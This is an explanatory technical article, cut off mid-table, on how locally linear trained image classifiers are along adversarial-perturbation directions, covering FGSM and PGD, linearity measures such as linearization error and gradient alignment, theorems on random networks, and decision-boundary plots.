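# How locally linear are trained neural networks along adversarial directions? The measurements and what they show

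## What local linearity means and how it can be measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, well-chosen changes to the pixels of a photograph, each too small to notice, cause a neural network to mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, often with high confidence. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed one of the earliest and best-known explanations, which is that networks fail in this way because they respond almost linearly to small input changes. Earlier speculation had blamed extreme non-linearity. The explanation depends on trained networks actually being this close to linear, and researchers have since tested whether they are, using several methods that do not all measure the same thing.

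An image classifier takes as input a list x of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset have 3,072 values each, and images from the larger ImageNet dataset typically have 150,528 when they enter a network. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, most often the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class.

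An attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x to raise the loss while the weights stay fixed. The perturbation budget ε caps the change to any single pixel. Common budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, which are eight and four of the 255 brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

### The linear explanation

Take the simplest possible classifier, one that computes a single score s(x) = w·x + b and chooses between two classes by the sign of s. Here w is a list of n weights, one per input coordinate. A perturbation δ moves the score by exactly w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the largest increase comes from pushing every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that δ = ε·sign(w). Every product is then positive or zero, and the score rises by

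ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn,

where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same however many coordinates there are, while the shift grows with n.

In a hypothetical example where m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the score moves by 0.12 with 3,072 coordinates and by 5.9 with 150,528. Random changes of the same size move the score far less, because positive and negative products cancel. If the weights all have the same size and a coin flip decides the sign of each pixel's change, the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.015 in the larger case, nearly 400 times smaller. A model can therefore be robust to random noise but vulnerable to a chosen perturbation of the same size.

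Goodfellow and colleagues extended this argument to neural networks, which they noted are often designed to behave almost linearly. A ReLU, the most common unit, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, so it is linear on either side of zero. Maxout units and LSTMs are also close to linear by design, because linear parts are easier to optimise, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay mostly in their near-linear range. A perturbation derived for a linear model should therefore also cause errors in a deep network.

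*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) points out a gap in the dot-product argument. The shift w·δ grows with n, but if weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the score w·x grows too, and the ratio between them stays constant. To illustrate this, Tanay and Griffin trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, once on the usual 28×28 images of the MNIST dataset and once on versions enlarged to 200×200 by interpolation. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the enlarged ones. That is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many dimensions did not make the classifier easier to fool.

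They also constructed two classes of images on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an image crosses its boundary only if the right half is turned grey and then the other colour, which would change a person's answer too.

Enlarged digits are a favourable case for the objection, though, because interpolated pixels are near copies of their neighbours, so signal and perturbation grow together by construction. Where the terms of w·x have mixed signs and largely cancel, the score grows more slowly than εmn, and high dimension does hurt. The argument therefore shows only that a linear model is fragile when ε‖w‖₁ is large compared with the margin by which it classifies its inputs correctly, and linearity alone doesn't determine whether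 that condition holds. Measurements of linearity bear on only one premise of the explanation, and a perfectly linear network could still be robust.

### Two attacks, one of them built on a linear approximation

A deep network has no single weight vector w, but near a given input the gradient of the loss does the same job. Write ℓ(x) for the loss at x and g = ∇ℓ(x) for its gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. To first order,

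ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·δ.

Maximising the right-hand side within the budget is the problem solved above, with g in place of w. The answer is

δ = ε·sign(g),

with a predicted rise in loss of ε‖g‖₁. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper. It needs one gradient computation and one step. If the gradient is constant throughout the box of allowed perturbations, FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation in it, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note.

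A constant gradient is enough to make FGSM exact, but it isn't necessary. In logistic regression the loss is a curved function of a linear score, yet FGSM is still exact, because the loss rises whenever the score for the correct answer falls, and one corner of the box lowers that score the most. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the examples FGSM made with the same ε. They counted the success of an attack that takes so little computation as evidence for linearity, but it is rather weak evidence, because FGSM only needs the signs of the gradient at the clean input to pick out some corner where the network errs, and the loss may bend a good deal on the way there.

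The main alternative takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the highest loss within the budget, and their tool for it is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s·sign(∇ℓ(xₜ))),

where s is a step size, generally smaller than ε, and Π moves any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the allowed range. The search usually begins at a random point in the box, and a careful evaluation repeats it from several. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, use 50 steps of size ε/4 and ten restarts.

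When the loss has a constant gradient, PGD with enough steps ends in the same corner of the L∞ ball as FGSM. The extra steps can help only when the loss is curved, because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step and can change direction. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, so the loss it reaches is only a lower bound on the worst case. That bound can be far too low under gradient masking, where gradients are a poor guide for the attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby.

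### Three claims under one name

"The network is locally linear" can mean that the network is exactly affine (linear plus a constant) between two points, that its gradient hardly changes between them, or that the gradient at one point predicts the value at the other. Discussions of the linear explanation often use these meanings interchangeably.

Exact affinity is the strictest form of local linearity. A network built from ReLUs and other piecewise-linear parts divides its input space into regions and is exactly affine on each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) divide a straight segment at points P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, including its two ends, so that a single affine map describes the network between each point and the next. Each of these stretches is a linear piece, and in a ReLU network the gradient is constant within the pieces that their algorithm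 finds. The network is exactly affine between an image and its adversarial version if the segment joining them is a single piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur took this to be the assumption behind the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but granted that the explanation needs only a reasonably constant gradient.

A function's gradient can stay nearly constant along a path no matter how many linear pieces the path crosses. For example, if a path crosses a thousand pieces whose gradients differ by a tenth of a percent in total, the function is still nearly linear along it.

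An accurate first-order prediction requires even less. Suppose the slope along a path starts at 1, then varies between 0.8 and 1.2 and averages 1. The prediction at the end of the path is then exactly right, even though the slope has differed from its starting value by up to a fifth. The gradient's components perpendicular to the path can also change completely without making the prediction less accurate, because they don't affect the values along the path.

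Conversely, if the gradient changes little within the length of a step, the linear prediction for that step is guaranteed to be accurate. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves this as a lemma. If a step along the gradient of a function f would change f by η were the gradient constant, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient within that distance. For example, if the gradient changes by no more than 10% within that distance, the predicted change is off by no more than 10%. The proof adds up the slope along the path.

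Counting linear pieces can therefore rule out exact affinity without ruling out the weaker claims. An accurate prediction at one endpoint does not show that the gradient stayed constant along the way.

### Logits, loss and decision boundary

One also has to ask what is supposed to be linear. In a ReLU network the logits near almost any input are exactly affine, z(x) = Wᵀx + b, where W gathers the effect of all the layers. Their second derivatives are therefore exactly zero there, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, remark in a footnote. The loss is another matter, because softmax and the logarithm come on top. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) gives the exact matrix of second derivatives of the cross-entropy loss for such a network:

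H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Here p is the list of class probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal. The middle factor is zero when one class has all the probability and sizeable when two or more classes share it. The curvature of the loss at a point therefore depends on how confident the network is there, even if the logits are linear.

The second-derivative matrix of a ReLU network's loss doesn't capture the network's kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the gradient jumps. At single points, it reflects the curvature of the softmax but not the bends that come from the network itself. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) proves that, at almost every point, this matrix has no negative eigenvalues. For a smooth function, that would make the loss convex, but the paper cautions that the loss is not convex.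 It illustrates this with a staircase function that is flat except for jumps at 1 and 2. The staircase's second derivative is zero at almost every point, even though the function rises.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the correct class's logit equals the highest logit among the other classes. If the logits are affine, the boundary between two classes is flat, even if the loss curves strongly. The boundary also determines whether a perturbed input counts as an error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore plot cross-sections of the boundary and of the loss surface separately.

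Published measurements use different ones of these objects. Sotoudeh and Thakur's piece counts are for the network's outputs, while most of the curvature and gradient measures below are for the loss. Some recent work follows a single logit. For example, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) tracks the score of the true class along the FGSM direction and sums its squared departures from linear behaviour.

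### How far from the input

Every ReLU network is exactly linear at a small enough scale, and hardly anyone expects a trained classifier to be linear across its whole input space. The dispute is about intermediate distances. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish scales by perturbation length, for random networks whose inputs have d coordinates and length √d. At the macroscopic scale, perturbations are comparable in length to the input, and the function may be very complicated. At the mesoscopic scale, they are much shorter than √d. ReLU networks also have a microscopic scale, where perturbations are much shorter than 1.

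*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) applies the same terms, "microscopic" and "mesoscopic", to trained networks. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU changes state, so the point stays within one linear piece. The mesoscopic scale is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial examples.

A perturbation that uses the full budget of 8/255 on every one of CIFAR-10's 3,072 coordinates has Euclidean length 1.7. An image whose pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 has length 28, so the perturbation is about 6% as long as the image. That is small, but it does not guarantee that the original and adversarial images lie on the same linear piece. How far a linear piece extends depends on the network, and training can influence it. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) describes an algorithm that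 finds a region around an input where the linear approximation is provably stable, and a training objective that enlarges that region.

### The measures

The most direct measure compares the true loss with its first-order prediction. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, define the linearization error of a perturbation as

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|

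and write γ(ε, x) for its largest value over all δ within the budget. Finding that maximum is itself a hard search. They ran 50 steps of PGD for it, so their reported γ is, strictly, a lower bound. From the definition it follows at once that

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

The two terms on the right separate the size of the gradient from the departure from linearity, which the linear explanation tends to combine. A network with γ = 0 can still be fragile if its gradient is large. Only a small gradient and a small γ together guarantee that the loss barely changes.

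Gradient alignment, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, looks at direction only. It is the average of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where every coordinate of η is a random number between −ε and ε. The value is 1 for a function that is linear within the budget and close to 0 when gradients at nearby points are almost at right angles to each other. Two features of the definition matter when reading results. The second point is random, so the measure describes the neighbourhood in general and no adversarial direction in particular. Such a point is also nearer than an FGSM example, at about 58% of the distance (a factor of 1/√3).

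A newer variant moves the second point to where an attack would put it. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, start from a randomly shifted input, take one attack step, and compute the cosine between the gradients before and after it. They call the result PertAlign. For a small step of size s in direction v they show that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (s²/2)·‖h⊥‖²,

where h is Hv/‖g‖, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. A loss that curves only along its own gradient direction therefore scores as perfectly aligned.

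Melamed and colleagues keep the length of the gradient in play. For a network output N and a displacement v, their relative gradient change is

α = ‖∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v)‖ / ‖∇N(x)‖.

If two gradients have equal length, α is 1 when the angle between them is 60° and 1.41 when they are at right angles. Even a cosine of 0.95 corresponds to an α of 0.32. A related measure, α_part, compares gradients only at neighbouring points along the displacement, which is divided into 100 equal steps. Small values of α_part can add up to a large α by the end of the path.

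The formal definition of mesoscopic linearity requires α to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows. This describes a trend, so it doesn't set a threshold for α below which a particular network counts as linear.

The input Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, Hᵢⱼ = ∂²ℓ/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ. Its sorted eigenvalues form the curvature profile, which has 3,072 numbers for a CIFAR-10 image. For a smooth loss and a small perturbation δ, the linearization error is roughly ½|δᵀHδ|. The error for an attack therefore depends on the curvature in the direction of δ, and a large eigenvalue in an unrelated direction may not affect it.

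To get around the kink problem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate the Hessian from gradients a finite distance h apart:

Hz ≈ (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)) / h.

The choice of h sets the scale of the measurement. If h is too small, the estimate reflects a single linear piece, while at larger values it also includes the bends between pieces.

Hessian eigenvalues also depend on the scale of the loss. Multiplying the loss by ten makes every eigenvalue ten times larger, even though the surface has the same shape. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) therefore divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient, and shows that this normalized curvature limits the linearization error relative to the gradient. γ has the same problem because it is measured in units of loss.

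### Linear logits with a curved loss

A simple two-class example shows how much these measures can differ. The margin is the correct logit minus the wrong one. Suppose it equals 4 − 8t along the path from a clean input (t = 0) to a perturbed one (t = 1). The margin is then exactly linear in t, and the network misclassifies the input once t exceeds 0.5. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). At t = 0, the loss is 0.018 and its slope is 8/(1 + e⁴), or 0.144.

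| t | Margin | Loss predicted from t = 0 | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.127 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.693 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 0.126 | 2.127 |
| 1 | −4 | 0.162 | 4.018 |

At the end of the path, the true loss is about 25 times the prediction. A second-order correction based on the curvature at t = 0 raises the prediction only to 0.73, because the loss curves most around the decision boundary, where its second derivative is 16, compared with 1.1 at the start.

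The other measures give a mixed verdict on the same function, assuming that the margin is linear in the input everywhere within the budget.

| Measure | On the margin | On the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linearization error at t = 1 | 0 | 3.86 |
| Second derivative along the path | 0 | 1.1 at t = 0, 16 at t = 0.5 |
| Relative gradient change α from t = 0 to t = 1 | 0 | 53.6 |
| Cosine between gradients at any two points | 1 | 1 |

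The cosine is 1 in both columns because the loss gradient always points in the same direction here and changes only in length, by a factor of e⁴. FGSM is exactly optimal for this network, even though the linear prediction of the loss that it relies on is badly wrong.

A large linearization error in the loss is thus poor evidence that the logits curve, at least on inputs that the network classifies with confidence. The sign of the error is more informative, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. If the logits are affine along a path, the first-order prediction never exceeds the true loss, so when the true loss is below the prediction, the logits must curve along that path.

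## What theory predicts at the distance of adversarial examples

Most proofs of near-linearity concern networks with random weights, as they are before training. Such a network is not a useful classifier, but its randomness lets mathematicians estimate its output, its gradient and how fast the gradient changes. Bubeck and colleagues used these estimates to prove that a single gradient step almost always flips the decision of a random two-layer network, and they presented this as theoretical confirmation of the linear explanation.

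### Output, gradient and distance

Their network has d inputs, k hidden neurons and one output,

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ(wᵢ·x),

whose sign decides between two classes. Each weight vector wᵢ consists of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, so its length is close to 1. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ψ is the activation function, such as a ReLU. The input x has length √d, which corresponds to coordinates of typical size 1.

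The output is then of order one, however large d and k are. Each wᵢ·x is Gaussian with variance 1, and a sum of k terms with random signs has a typical size of √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels. The length of the gradient is also of order one, because the gradient is the same kind of sum, with vectors of length about 1 in place of numbers.

If ψ is smooth, the second derivative of f in any one direction chosen in advance is of order 1/d. The largest second derivative over all directions is of order 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, because a d-dimensional space has exponentially many distinct directions. Moving a distance R therefore changes the gradient by at most about R/√d, which is small compared with the gradient as long as R is much smaller than √d.

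The output is about 1 and changes at a rate of about 1 per unit of distance, and that rate persists well beyond a distance of 1, so a step of constant length along the gradient is enough to change the output's sign. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072 and the input's length √d is about 55, a step of length 1 is roughly a fiftieth of the input's length. For ImageNet, where d = 150,528 and √d is about 388, it is less than three thousandths.

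Tanay and Griffin's objection about dimension does not apply here, because the terms of wᵢ·x largely cancel. For a ReLU network without bias terms, f(x) equals ∇f(x)·x exactly, so the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, is the input's length times the absolute cosine of the angle between the input and the gradient. That cosine is about 1/√d in a random network, but training can change it.

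### ReLU networks at image sizes

A ReLU network has no useful second derivatives, so Bubeck and colleagues bound the number of neurons that switch on or off between x and x + δ. The effect on the gradient is easy to calculate if the network is very wide and the direction is chosen without looking at the weights. If the angle between x and x + δ is θ radians, each neuron switches with probability θ/π. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length about 1/√k, and because the signs are random, the squared length of the total change is about θ/π. The squared length of the gradient itself is about 1/2, since half the neurons are active. The relative gradient change α is therefore about √(2θ/π).

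| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| Input length, √d | 55 | 388 |
| Median distance to a change of sign, by linear estimate | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Neurons that switch over a distance of 1 | 0.57% | 0.08% |
| α over a distance of 1 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Length of a full-budget perturbation (8/255 and 4/255) | 3.5 | 12 |
| α over that distance | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The last two rows assume that pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5 and are then rescaled so that the image has length √d. Under the same assumption, FGSM would flip a typical input at about 2/255 per pixel in the smaller case and 0.3/255 in the larger.

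At a fixed distance, α falls only as the fourth root of d, so multiplying the number of inputs by 49 reduces α by a factor of about 2.6. The network is far from exactly affine. With 10,000 neurons and d = 3,072, about 57 neurons switch over a distance of 1. The path therefore crosses about 57 borders between linear pieces, while the gradient changes by 11%.

An attacker's displacement depends on the weights, because it is computed from the gradient. Bubeck and colleagues therefore bound the change in the gradient for all displacements up to length R at once, which makes the constants large. With a million neurons and R = 1, one of the two terms in their ReLU bound is about 35 for d = 3,072 and 23 for d = 150,528, while the gradient's length is 0.71. The bound is therefore too loose to guarantee local linearity at these sizes. It applies in the limit of large d, with k between roughly d·log²d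 and exp(d^0.24).

Their experiments are more informative about moderate sizes. They tested 100 inputs on each of 100 random networks per setting. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, a gradient step flipped the sign every time, and the average step needed stayed about the same as d and k grew. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly once d and k were large enough. They allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which at d = 50 is longer than the input, so the nearly constant average step is better evidence than the success rate.

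### Depth, width and activation

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, for random ReLU networks of any fixed depth in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They show that enough neurons stay active within a radius of about √(log d) of the input to keep the gradient's norm above some constant. An attacker who follows the gradient continuously must therefore flip the sign of the output after a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors. The proof allows the gradient to change direction along the way, so it does not rely on near-linearity.

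They also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate odd from even MNIST digits. For most of 1,000 digits, rescaled to length 28, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units. This result supports the predicted distance in trained networks, but it doesn't test linearity because the attack takes many steps.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the requirement that layers shrink. Their theorem holds for any fixed depth if, for instance, each layer's width is polynomial in every other layer's width. The proof relies on near-linearity. They write the difference between two gradients as a sum, with one term per layer for the neurons that switch there, and show that the sum is small throughout a ball around the input.

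The proof requires even the narrowest layer to be very wide, with at least (Cℓ·log d_max)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. Even with C = ℓ = 1 and d_max = 150,528, that is more than 10²⁵⁸ units. The conclusion also depends on depth, since Bartlett and colleagues prove that when depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes an almost constant function and has no adversarial examples.

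Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limit on width and allowed a broad class of activations, including non-smooth ones. They prove only that f is nearly linear along its gradient direction and make no claim about the rest of the neighbourhood. This is a weaker linearity result than Bubeck and Bartlett's, but it is closer to what an attack uses. In the two-layer case, the gradient depends on the neurons' responses to x, which involve only the products wᵢ·x. Once those products are known, the rest of each weight vector is still random, and Montanari and Wu use that randomness to calculate the output at the end of the gradient step.

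Work from 2025 and 2026 extends the results to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) does so without relying on near-linearity. One of its theorems requires a random first convolutional layer and activations with ψ(−z) = −ψ(z), but the later layers can have any weights that are independent of the first. The proof uses the set of inputs obtained by rotating the input x in the space of its channels. The network's output is positive on half of this set and negative on the other half, and in high dimensions nearly every input in the set is close to one where the output has the opposite sign.

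The theorem gives no method for finding the nearby point. Its bound also depends on the number of channels at each position, and the three channels of a colour photograph are too few for the bound to be useful. The theorem still shows that adversarial examples can exist in networks that may be strongly non-linear, so their existence alone is poor evidence for linearity. Near-linearity does help explain why one gradient step finds them.

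Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example in random convolutional networks of fixed depth, if widths don't increase too much from layer to layer. They find a lower bound on the gradient's length, then show that the gradient changes by at most a third of that bound within the radius they need. Their proof requires smooth activations, but they conjecture that the result also holds for ReLUs.

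### Why training leaves some directions random

None of these theorems covers a fully trained network, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves near-linearity. In 2024 Melamed and colleagues gave a partial answer for two-layer networks

N(x) = Σ uᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

with m neurons, whose training data all lie in a linear subspace P of dimension ℓ < d. The setting comes from Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Gradient descent trains the first-layer weights wᵢ, while the output weights uᵢ stay at their random initial values of ±1/√m.

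By the chain rule, the gradient of the training loss with respect to wᵢ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. These inputs all lie in P, so every update to wᵢ does too, and the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P never changes. That part also stays independent of what the network learns, because the network's output on training data doesn't depend on it. The random-network argument therefore still works for perturbations perpendicular to P.

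Write Π for the projection onto the directions perpendicular to P. Suppose that σ′ changes at a rate of at most L and never falls below some β > 0. Theorem 4.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − q over the initial weights, every x in P and every v perpendicular to P with length at most R satisfy

‖Π(∇N(x) − ∇N(x + v))‖ ≤ 20LR(√(log(m/q)/(d − ℓ)) + log(1/q)/m).

Theorem 4.2 gives a lower bound on the gradient itself, for d ≥ 2·log(1/q):

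‖Π∇N(x)‖ ≥ β√(1 − 2√(log(1/q)/d)).

The proof of the second bound treats the untrained part of each weight vector as having d random coordinates, although it has only d − ℓ. The bound should therefore include an extra factor of about √((d − ℓ)/d), which is close to 1 when ℓ is much smaller than d.

Corollary 4.3 combines these two results to show that the change in the projected gradient becomes negligible relative to the projected gradient's length if β stays above a constant, d − ℓ grows in proportion to d, m grows at least in proportion to d − ℓ, and R is much smaller than √(d − ℓ). For perturbations perpendicular to the data, this is the same near-linearity that Bubeck and colleagues proved for random networks.

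### From the theorem to practical networks

Real images lie only roughly in a low-dimensional subspace. In 2023 Melamed and colleagues found that 95% of the variance is captured by 216 principal components in CIFAR-10 and 153 in MNIST. The remaining 5% still produces weight updates in the other directions, so the weight components in those directions stay near their initial values only if the updates remain small over the whole of training.

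With ℓ = 216, m = d = 3,072, L = 1 and a 5% chance of failure, Theorem 4.1 allows the gradient to change by about 1.3 over a distance of 1. The guaranteed minimum length of the gradient is at most 0.97β, where β is 1 or less for common activations. The allowed change is larger than this minimum, so the bound is uninformative at this size, as with random ReLU networks.

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, weakens this mechanism. It shrinks the untrained components at every step, and training on the data does not restore them. In a hypothetical run of 78,000 steps with step size 0.1 and penalty strength 0.0005, they shrink to 2% of their initial size. The network may remain as linear in those directions, but its gradient there becomes about 50 times smaller. Melamed and colleagues proved in 2023 that weight decay has this effect and that smaller initial weights have a similar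 one.

They also tested smaller initial weights on three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 components. The smaller weights made unrestricted attacks and attacks perpendicular to the data subspace harder, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace. Unrestricted attacks therefore seem to use the perpendicular directions in this setting, although the projection guarantees that such directions exist.

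The 2023 paper also proves that a short perturbation perpendicular to P flips the decision of a ReLU network, and that one direction works for every input in P. The proof requires d − ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight neurons at CIFAR-10's size. Corollary 4.3 requires many neurons, so the two results apply to different networks. In the wide case, if the gradient is nearly constant and has length at least β, a step of about |N(x)|/β changes the sign of N, provided that the step is much shorter than √d. For inputs on the classification margin, the 2023 paper estimates that |N(x)| is at most of order log²d. This is negligible next to √d as d goes to infinity, but at CIFAR-10's d of 3,072, log²d is about 64 and √d is about 55.

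The other assumptions are also hard to drop. In 2024 Melamed and colleagues explained that with ReLUs, the number of neurons that switch depends on the trained weights and therefore on the data, so the count used for random networks no longer applies. Without a minimum slope β, σ′ could be almost zero at every active neuron. They suggest that stronger assumptions about the data could replace both conditions, and they leave deeper networks to future work.

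Convolution adds another difficulty. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, and each training update adds a weighted sum of image patches to it. Patches from a varied dataset span all 27 dimensions, so training may leave no part of the filter at its initial value.

The theorem covers only perturbations perpendicular to the data subspace P. Attacks on real classifiers can also move within P, where training has changed the weights and the theorem does not limit how quickly the gradient changes.

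## Logits traced along the path to an adversarial example

To check whether a trained network is nearly linear in the directions that attacks take, researchers choose an input x and a direction v, feed the network x + tv for many values of t, and plot every logit against t. If the logits are affine along the path, each plot is a straight line. A bend shows that a logit's slope along v has changed, but the plot doesn't show the gradient's other components.

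When the logits are affine in t, class j has the highest logit only where its line lies above all the others, which happens on at most one interval of t. So once the correct class no longer has the highest logit, it cannot have it again farther along the path.

### One digit and ten logits

In an early plot of this kind, Goodfellow and colleagues traced all ten logits of an ordinarily trained maxout network as they moved an MNIST image of a 4 along the FGSM direction, for positive and negative values of ε. They called the curves "conspicuously piecewise linear" and found that the wrong classifications were stable over wide ranges of ε. They took this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely through input space. On the linear view, a perturbation can fool the network if it points roughly along the gradient and is large enough.

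The plot covers only one input. A maxout network is built from linear pieces, so its logits are piecewise linear along any straight path, and how close they come to linear depends on how many bends fall within the perturbation budget and how much the slopes change at each one. The architecture also partly explains the stable wrong answers at large ε. The network has finitely many pieces, so any straight path eventually enters its last one, where the logits are exactly affine. Any two logits can cross at most once there, and after the last crossing the winning class no longer changes. Goodfellow and colleagues followed the path far enough for the images to become "rubbish" inputs that belong to no class, and straightness at that distance has little bearing on perturbations too small to notice.

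### Maps of the classes in two dimensions

Adding a second direction to the plot gives a two-dimensional map of the network's predictions. *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, 2016) shows such maps for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Pal and Vidal, 2020) reproduces them. Each map is centred on an image. The horizontal axis is the gradient direction that the attack uses, the vertical axis is a random direction at right angles to it, and both run from −ε to ε. White marks the class the network predicts for the image, and other shades mark other classes. The maps are called "church-window plots" because they resemble stained glass.

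On most maps, the class changes on one side of the image, across a nearly straight boundary, and moving along the random axis makes little difference. Goodfellow (2016), in the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, showed these maps alongside maps with two random axes to argue that adversarial examples are not noise. Pal and Vidal take the maps as evidence that decision boundaries are locally flat, which their own theory assumes.

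Affine logits would produce maps like these. The boundary would be straight, and it would be within a degree or so of vertical because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about 0.018 with the gradient. But the maps are a weak test of linearity. The average second derivative of a function over random directions is the mean of all 3,072 Hessian eigenvalues, so strong curvature in a few directions would hardly appear along a random axis. The maps also show only the winning class, and the logits can bend substantially along the horizontal axis without bending the boundary. Maps of different images are also hard to compare because each map's axes are often rescaled to run from −1 to 1, as *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of galaxy classifiers, points out.

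Some networks do produce curved boundaries on such maps. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* places a fixed filter, modelled on electrical connections between retinal cells, in front of a ResNet-50 image classifier. With the filter, the region of the correct class became closed and roughly circular. The region did not have this shape when the same network used other defences.

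In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) replaced the random axis with further adversarial directions. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the nearest point on the boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled random mixtures of these directions. The distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between one direction and the next, but in a minority of cases the boundary was much farther away in between.

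The search by Paiton and colleagues also allows a test of linearity across directions. If the logits are affine, each of the nine gaps between the correct logit and another has the same gradient everywhere. The squares of that gradient's components along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length, so 50 perpendicular directions cannot all reach the boundary within √(50/9)·D, or about 2.4D, where D is the shortest distance to the boundary. Paiton and colleagues describe the boundary as only marginally farther away throughout large subspaces than at its nearest point. If "marginally" means a factor below 2.4 across all 50 directions, the gradient must change from one adversarial direction to another, even if the logits are nearly linear along each one.

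Pal and Vidal also tested the linear approximation numerically, on a four-layer ReLU network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They compared the network's accuracy on perturbed digits with the accuracy of its linear approximation at each clean digit.

| Attack | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy of the linear approximation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One gradient step | 63.0% | 48.3% |
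| PGD | 47.7% | 85.6% |

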